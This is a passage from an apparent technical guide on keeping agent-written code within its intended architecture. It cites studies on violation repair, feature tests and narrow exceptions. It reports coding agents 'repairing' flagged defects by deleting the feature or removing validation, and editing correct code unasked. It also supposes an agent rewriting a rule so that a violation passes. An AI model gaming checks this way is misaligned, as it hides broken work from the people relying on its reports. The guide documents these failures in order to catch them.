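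The same version of the same tool should analyse every snapshot, including the old ones, as in a long agent run. Lefever, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Consensus Among Technical Debt Detection Tools*, ran six tools on ten Java projects and found that they disagreed even about size and cycles. When two tools each listed a project's 20 most complex files, the lists shared only about 11 to 14 files.

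For the catalogue application, the results might look like this:

| | March | September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 100,000 | 130,000 | +30% |
| Cycles between packages | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Cycles per 100,000 lines | 10.0 | 9.2 | −8% |
| Packages in the largest cycle | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| Forbidden dependencies | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Total cognitive complexity | 8,000 | 11,200 | +40% |
| Complexity per thousand lines | 80 | 86 | +8% |
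| Earlier tests that now fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cycle density has improved, but there are two more cycles and the largest has more than doubled in size. Complexity has risen faster than the amount of code, so code growth explains only part of the rise. A team that looked only at the third row would miss these increases.

The table includes a row for failing tests because broken behaviour may hinder later work more than untidy structure does, as the SWE-Maintain study from the previous section suggests. That study, *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks on code they had changed themselves than on code developers had changed. The projects were small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and each sequence had only three changes, so this is weak evidence about large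 systems.

#### Finding out where a change came from

The monthly table shows that the structure has changed, but not who changed it. For that, the team can list every dependency between packages in each snapshot and look for new ones:

```
new_links = links(september) - links(march)
for link in new_links:
    print(link, first_commit_with(link))
```

A reviewer can then check whether each new link fits the intended design and whether the commit that introduced it was agent-assisted. In the catalogue, the reviewer might find that the largest cycle grew because one agent's commit made `shared/` import `orders/`. This finding is more useful than the count because the team can act on it.

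It is also more realistic than comparing violation rates. If a team's agents make 200 commits a month to code covered by import rules, the team would expect about seven violations a year at the rates Ghimire and Damian found. It would expect about four if the agents broke rules only as often as everyone else. Chance could easily produce a difference of three, so a single team is unlikely to learn from its own numbers whether its agents are worse than its developers, though it can still investigate all seven violations.

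Complexity changes in many more commits, so the team can learn more by comparing it over time. If complexity rose by 2% a month before adoption and by 6% a month afterwards, the next step is to look for another explanation, such as a large new feature or the departure of an experienced developer. A similar repository at the same company, where agents do little of the work, can serve as a control. If complexity growth also sped up there, agents are a less likely cause. A single control is still useful, though it can't rule out coincidence.

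Version history can reveal connections that dependency graphs miss. Lefever and colleagues found that records of which files change together were more closely related to how often a file had needed bug fixes and other changes than most measures based only on the code were. The records and the counts of fixes and changes came from the same period of each project's history, so the result doesn't show that the records predict future problems. If `web/product_badge.ts` and `stock/settings.ts` keep changing in the same commits with no import between them, they may share a storage key. Agents complicate this measure because their larger commits put more unrelated files together. It is safer to count only pairs of files that change together in small commits, and to read a few of those commits before drawing a conclusion.

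Larsen and Moghaddam recommend treating six months of data as preliminary and looking again after at least twelve months. But the team can repair a forbidden dependency as soon as the check finds it.

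## Getting violations repaired without losing the feature

Teams often find a violation and then leave it in the code. In *Real-Time Reflexion Modelling in Architecture Reconciliation*, Buckley, Ali and colleagues (2015) watched five architects at four financial companies compare their systems with their intended designs. At least four months later, none of the five had removed more than half of the violations, two had removed none, and nobody planned to fix the rest.

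Three of the five architects changed the model to allow what the code already did, and only one changed any code. He redirected a small group of calls to an existing interface because that violation "particularly offends" him. The architects said they lacked the people to make repairs, new features came first, and the violations had become too embedded. One architect who changed nothing had only four violations on his diagram, but they came from 154 separate dependencies in the code.

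Some of the changes to the model were reasonable. One team told its architect that going through the official interfaces would make the system too slow, and he agreed. Another architect tried out a repair in the tool, saw that it would create a circular dependency, and gave it up.

### Fixing violations before they accumulate

Pinto, Terra and colleagues (2017), in *Introducing an Architectural Conformance Process in Continuous Integration*, had a much better result on a Java project that grew from about 8,500 to 13,700 lines. Their tool, ArchCI, checked the dependency rules whenever a developer submitted code, and rejected any that broke one. Over six releases the team added 44 rules and the tool found 42 violations. All 42 were removed before the next release, usually on the same day.

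The team began with eight rules and added between four and fifteen per release, so it never faced more than 13 violations at once. Pinto and colleagues advise adding rules only as fast as the team can fix the violations they uncover. They cite a large banking application whose original structure took an estimated 2,100 person-days to restore.

This was one small project, and one developer both wrote the rules and fixed the violations. Six of the 42 violations disappeared in a step recorded as a correction to the rules, so the developer may not have repaired all 42 in the code. Still, the two studies together suggest that violations are much easier to get fixed while they are new and few.

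More recent figures for AI-written code cover ordinary code problems, not broken design rules. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked 464,900 issues that AI-assisted commits had introduced and found 22.7% of them still in the latest code. The other 77.3% may not all have been repaired, because an issue also disappears when someone deletes the code containing it.

### Repair with and without located findings

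The experiment in *Fixed or Deleted?*, by Laura Wynter, distinguishes repair from deletion. An earlier section described its 25 pull requests with 31 planted defects and five without any, and some results for agents working alone. The study mainly compares those agents with agents that received a list of findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker that Wynter's company develops and sells. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but no code.

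Three Claude models attempted every pull request five times under each condition, which gives 125 runs per model on the flawed pull requests. The agents could read and edit files and use a command line, but they had no build tools, so they could not compile the code or run tests. Wynter's team later built nearly all of the repaired versions and inspected them for missing features. These are the runs that passed:

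| Model | Alone | With findings | Mean cost per change, alone | Mean cost, with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 (26%) | 86 (69%) | $0.18 | $0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57 (46%) | 113 (90%) | $0.06 | $0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56 (45%) | 116 (93%) | $0.91 | $1.73 |

When given the checker's findings, Sonnet repaired twice as many runs as Fable did without them, at about a fifth of the cost. These costs include using the checker but not its licence.

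Most of the improvement came from rules that an agent could not see in the code. The next table gives repairs before the build check, as "alone → with findings":

| Model | Visible in the code, of 15 | Project convention, of 40 | Architecture rule, of 45 | Several defects, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 → 11 | 11 → 38 | 5 → 35 | 4 → 23 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 15 → 15 | 20 → 40 | 19 → 41 | 5 → 22 |
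| Fable 5.1 | 14 → 15 | 21 → 40 | 13 → 45 | 8 → 25 |

A defect visible in the code might be a renamed function that some callers still call by its old name, while an architecture defect might be a data module that imports a web route. The agents could usually fix an architecture defect once they knew about it, so their main difficulty was discovering the rule it broke.

Haiku's drop from 15 to 11 comes from a single pull request. The change made a function require an extra input, which broke four existing calls, but the checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped. Without the checker's findings, it had repaired all four calls every time. A team that sends findings to an agent should therefore ask it to look for other cases of the same problem.

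The study may overstate the improvement. The checker already had each project's rules, including the kinds the study later broke, while a real team's list would have gaps. Agents that received the checker's findings also got different instructions and could make a second attempt if problems remained. Wynter published the outcome of every run, so others can check the statistics. But the agents' changes and the scoring rules are available only under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders can't easily check whether each run was scored correctly.

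#### General reviews and free tools

For comparison, the study tested Haiku and Sonnet with review comments from GitHub Copilot in its default configuration. Haiku repaired 32% of runs and Sonnet 46%, about the same as without help. Copilot had the projects' contributor guides but no review instructions written for it.

Nine free analysis tools, also with default settings, together detected 8 of the 31 defects, while CodeAssure detected all 31, though seven only partially. As the study acknowledges, this difference reflects which tools had the rules more than which tool is better. Several of the free tools accept custom rules, so a team that writes its own dependency checks could catch many of the same defects without buying anything. The ordinary Rust build gave the best free result, catching six of ten Rust defects. Three of the six were forbidden dependencies that created a cycle between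 packages, which causes a Rust build to fail.

#### Changes that needed no repair

Working alone, Sonnet and Fable changed the code in every run on the five correct pull requests, and Haiku did so in 16 of 25 runs. Five of Fable's changes deleted the feature. When the checker reported nothing, the agents changed the code in none of the 75 runs.

The agents working alone had been told to review the change and fix any problems, while the others had been told to fix the findings, and there were no findings. The comparison therefore doesn't show that findings make an agent more cautious, but it does support starting a repair agent only when there is something specific to repair.

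### How deleting the feature clears the finding

The planted defect was usually in a file that the pull request had added, so an agent can remove the defect by deleting the file, which also removes the new feature. In the catalogue example, deleting the cache would remove the forbidden database import, and the dependency check would pass.

CodeAssure normally reports a new file that has disappeared as a problem in its own right. Wynter repeated the experiment with this deletion check turned off. The table shows how many of 125 runs ended with the defect gone and the feature removed:

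| Model | Alone | Findings, deletion check off | Findings, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

When given only the findings, Sonnet deleted features about as often as it did without them, and Haiku deleted them more often. With the deletion check on, the share of runs with a repair that passed the build check rose from 54% to 69% for Haiku, from 70% to 90% for Sonnet and from 85% to 93% for Fable. Fable's increase could be due to chance (p = 0.25).

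A team that counted only the remaining defects would have missed these deletions. By that measure, the agents without the deletion check succeeded in 86%, 97% and 100% of runs. Fable would also rank above Sonnet when both work alone (80% against 72%), although Fable repaired the violation in slightly fewer runs and deleted the feature more often.

Automated repair programs also removed features to pass tests, long before language models wrote code. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the output of GenProg, a program that made random edits to faulty software until the tests passed. Of 110 patches that passed, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues then built a program that could only delete code, and it found at least as many correct patches as GenProg. Some of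 the original acceptance tests checked only that the repaired program finished without reporting an error, so a program that did nothing could pass.

### A two-part acceptance test

Suppose the main branch follows all the rules and passes all its tests, and an agent's pull request adds both a feature and a violation. Undoing the whole pull request restores the main branch, so the result always passes the dependency check and every existing test. Even together, those checks can't distinguish repairing the violation from deleting the feature. The team also needs a test for the feature, which fails on the main branch because the feature is not there yet.

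For the catalogue cache, the feature test could count database queries:

```
get("/catalogue")                  # the first request fills the cache
with count_queries() as queries:
    get("/catalogue")              # the second should not need the database
assert queries.total == 0
```

The counter has to include every query that reaches the database, whichever layer sends it, so that the test doesn't depend on how the agent organises the code. Of the four versions below, only the repair that keeps the cache passes both checks:

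| Version of the code | Dependency check | Feature test |
|---|---|---|
| Main branch, before the cache | Passes | Fails |
| Agent's change, with the direct query | Fails | Passes |
| "Repair" that deletes the cache | Passes | Fails |
| Repair that fills the cache through `data/` | Passes | Passes |

The first two rows also test the checks themselves. If the feature test passes on the main branch, it isn't measuring the feature. If it fails on the agent's original change, either the feature never worked or the test is wrong. The team should settle this before asking for a repair. They should also keep the test where the repairing agent cannot edit it.

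A repair must also pass the usual build and the full test suite. Wynter's later check covered 851 runs that had looked like repairs, and 75 failed it. Fifty of these, all in Rust and C++, did not compile, and agents that can run a compiler would probably have noticed. Another 21 were Python repairs that kept the new file but removed what it did. In those pull requests, a data-format module imported a function from a higher layer to validate its input, and the agent removed the validation along with the import. The deletion check missed these repairs because it looked only for missing or emptied files. A feature test that submits invalid data and expects an error would have caught them.

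Some changes have no behaviour to test, such as moving code between modules. A reviewer can then list what the repair removed:

```
git diff --name-only --diff-filter=D with_violation repaired
git diff with_violation repaired | grep '^-.*function '
```

`with_violation` and `repaired` are the branch before and after the repair. The first command prints deleted files, and the second prints most deleted functions. For each one, the reviewer asks where its work happens now. A rule against deleting anything would block some correct repairs. For example, when an agent has written a second date parser, the repair is to delete it and call the first. The feature test still passes because the page still shows the right date.

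### How two companies keep agents' code in order

Two AI companies have described projects in which agents wrote all the code. The accounts are useful as descriptions of practice, but employees wrote them about their own company's product, and neither counts violations or compares the project with one run differently.

At OpenAI, a team that began with three engineers used the company's Codex agent to write about a million lines of code in five months. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team divided each business area into a fixed series of layers, from data types to the user interface, and limited which layers could depend on which. Custom lint rules and structural tests enforce these limits, and their error messages include instructions for the agent on how to fix the violation. Lopopolo says teams usually postpone this kind of architecture until they have hundreds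 of engineers, but need it early when they work with agents.

The rules did not prevent all decay, because Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the code, including poor ones. At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote down "golden principles", such as using shared utility packages instead of writing new helper functions, and scheduled agents to look for code that violated them. These agents open small pull requests, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

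Such short reviews suit mechanical repairs, but a minute is too short to check whether a merged function has lost a special case. The project also has few checks that block a merge, on the reasoning that fixing mistakes later takes little effort, while waiting delays a lot of work. That reasoning is weaker for a forbidden dependency, which other agents may copy before the clean-up runs. Lopopolo says the team does not yet know how the structure will hold up over years.

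Anthropic's example is a C compiler, which translates C code into a form a computer can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes how 16 agents worked on it at once for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. Because models often rewrite functions that already exist, Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicate code. Another agent criticised the design and made structural changes.

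The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can compile the Linux kernel. But near the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini had to add continuous integration with stricter checks. Even then, attempts to fix the compiler's remaining limitations often broke something else. Carlini calls the code reasonable but nowhere near the work of an expert. The compiler designer Chris Lattner compares it to "a competent textbook implementation" in a review quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. The project used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models.

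A clean-up agent needs the same limits as any other repair agent. In Wynter's experiment, agents told to find and fix problems in general edited correct code in most runs, and a scheduled agent told the same would do it every day. It is safer to give the agent specific findings to fix, such as duplicate date parsers or a dependency cycle, and to run the full test suite before and after its changes.

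### Keeping exceptions narrow

When a new rule reveals a violation, Pinto and colleagues say the team can change the code, reconsider the rule, or record the violation as technical debt, meaning work it has put off. ArchCI has a setting for debt that turns an error into a warning, but it applies to a whole rule, so it would also let new violations through. Changing the model, as Buckley's architects did, has the same drawback. If a team draws an arrow from the controllers to the database so that one slow page can query it, every other controller is then allowed to do the same.

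Exceptions in code can be too broad as well. SonarQube, which the previous section described, offers two ways to silence a warning in Java. One comment silences every rule on a single line, and an annotation silences a single rule throughout a method or class. *CodeCureAgent* (2025), which describes an agent that fixes or silences such warnings, tells the agent to prefer the comment because the annotation may hide problems in code that somebody adds later. For a design rule, the best exception covers one rule on one line. ESLint allows this:

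```
// Exception: checkout needs live stock counts within 200 ms, and
// the data layer takes 900 ms. Reads counts only, so withdrawn
// products do not matter. Do not copy.
// Approved by R. Osei. Review by 1 March 2027.
// eslint-disable-next-line no-restricted-imports
import { query } from "../database/connection";
```

The reason lets a later reader judge whether the exception still makes sense, for instance after somebody makes the data layer faster. The words "do not copy" are there because agents imitate nearby code. As with additions to a baseline, a person should approve each exception.

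Without a review date, exceptions tend to stay. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 7,357 comments that silence warnings in 46 Python projects. In the ten projects studied closely, the number of comments tended to keep growing, and 50.8% of them no longer silenced anything. A comment that silences nothing now can still hide a warning later. The study found 59 comments that may have accidentally hidden at least 184 later warnings, and six of the 59 had been useless before that. ESLint can report comments that silence nothing, so a team can delete them automatically.

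An exception is also weak evidence that the checker was wrong. Hu and colleagues list false alarms among the common reasons for silencing a warning, but *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) found that they explained only a minor share of silenced warnings in Java projects. It also found that silencing many of the warnings left technical debt behind. Neither study looked specifically at architecture rules.

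### Rules that no longer fit the system

If a rule suddenly produces many violations, the rule itself may be wrong. One rule in the ArchCI project allowed service classes to depend only on controllers. It flagged so much code that the developer removed it as unsuitable. Pinto and colleagues later pointed out that the rule had also forbidden Java's standard library, which almost every class uses. Correcting the wording might have saved the rule.

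Other rules become useless without producing any violations. The same developer found a rule about a module that no longer existed. Such a rule always passes, so a team may wrongly assume it protects something. A checker can detect this by reporting any rule whose folders match no files. At the end of the study, the researchers and the developer reviewed all the rules. They dropped those unrelated to the architecture, such as one about which classes could use Java's ordinary list type, and combined the rest into 14.

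OpenAI's team had a similar problem with its instructions to agents. It first put everything in one large AGENTS.md file, which filled up with outdated rules that agents could not tell from current ones. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents. A scheduled agent now looks for documents that don't match the code and proposes corrections.

Letting an agent update documents to match the code works for descriptions but is risky for rules. If a document lists the product pages under `web/shop/` and they have moved to `web/catalogue/`, the document is wrong and the agent can correct it. If the document has a rule that only `data/` queries the database, and a controller also queries it, the agent might change the rule to allow the violation. A person should therefore approve any edit to a sentence about what code must or must not do.
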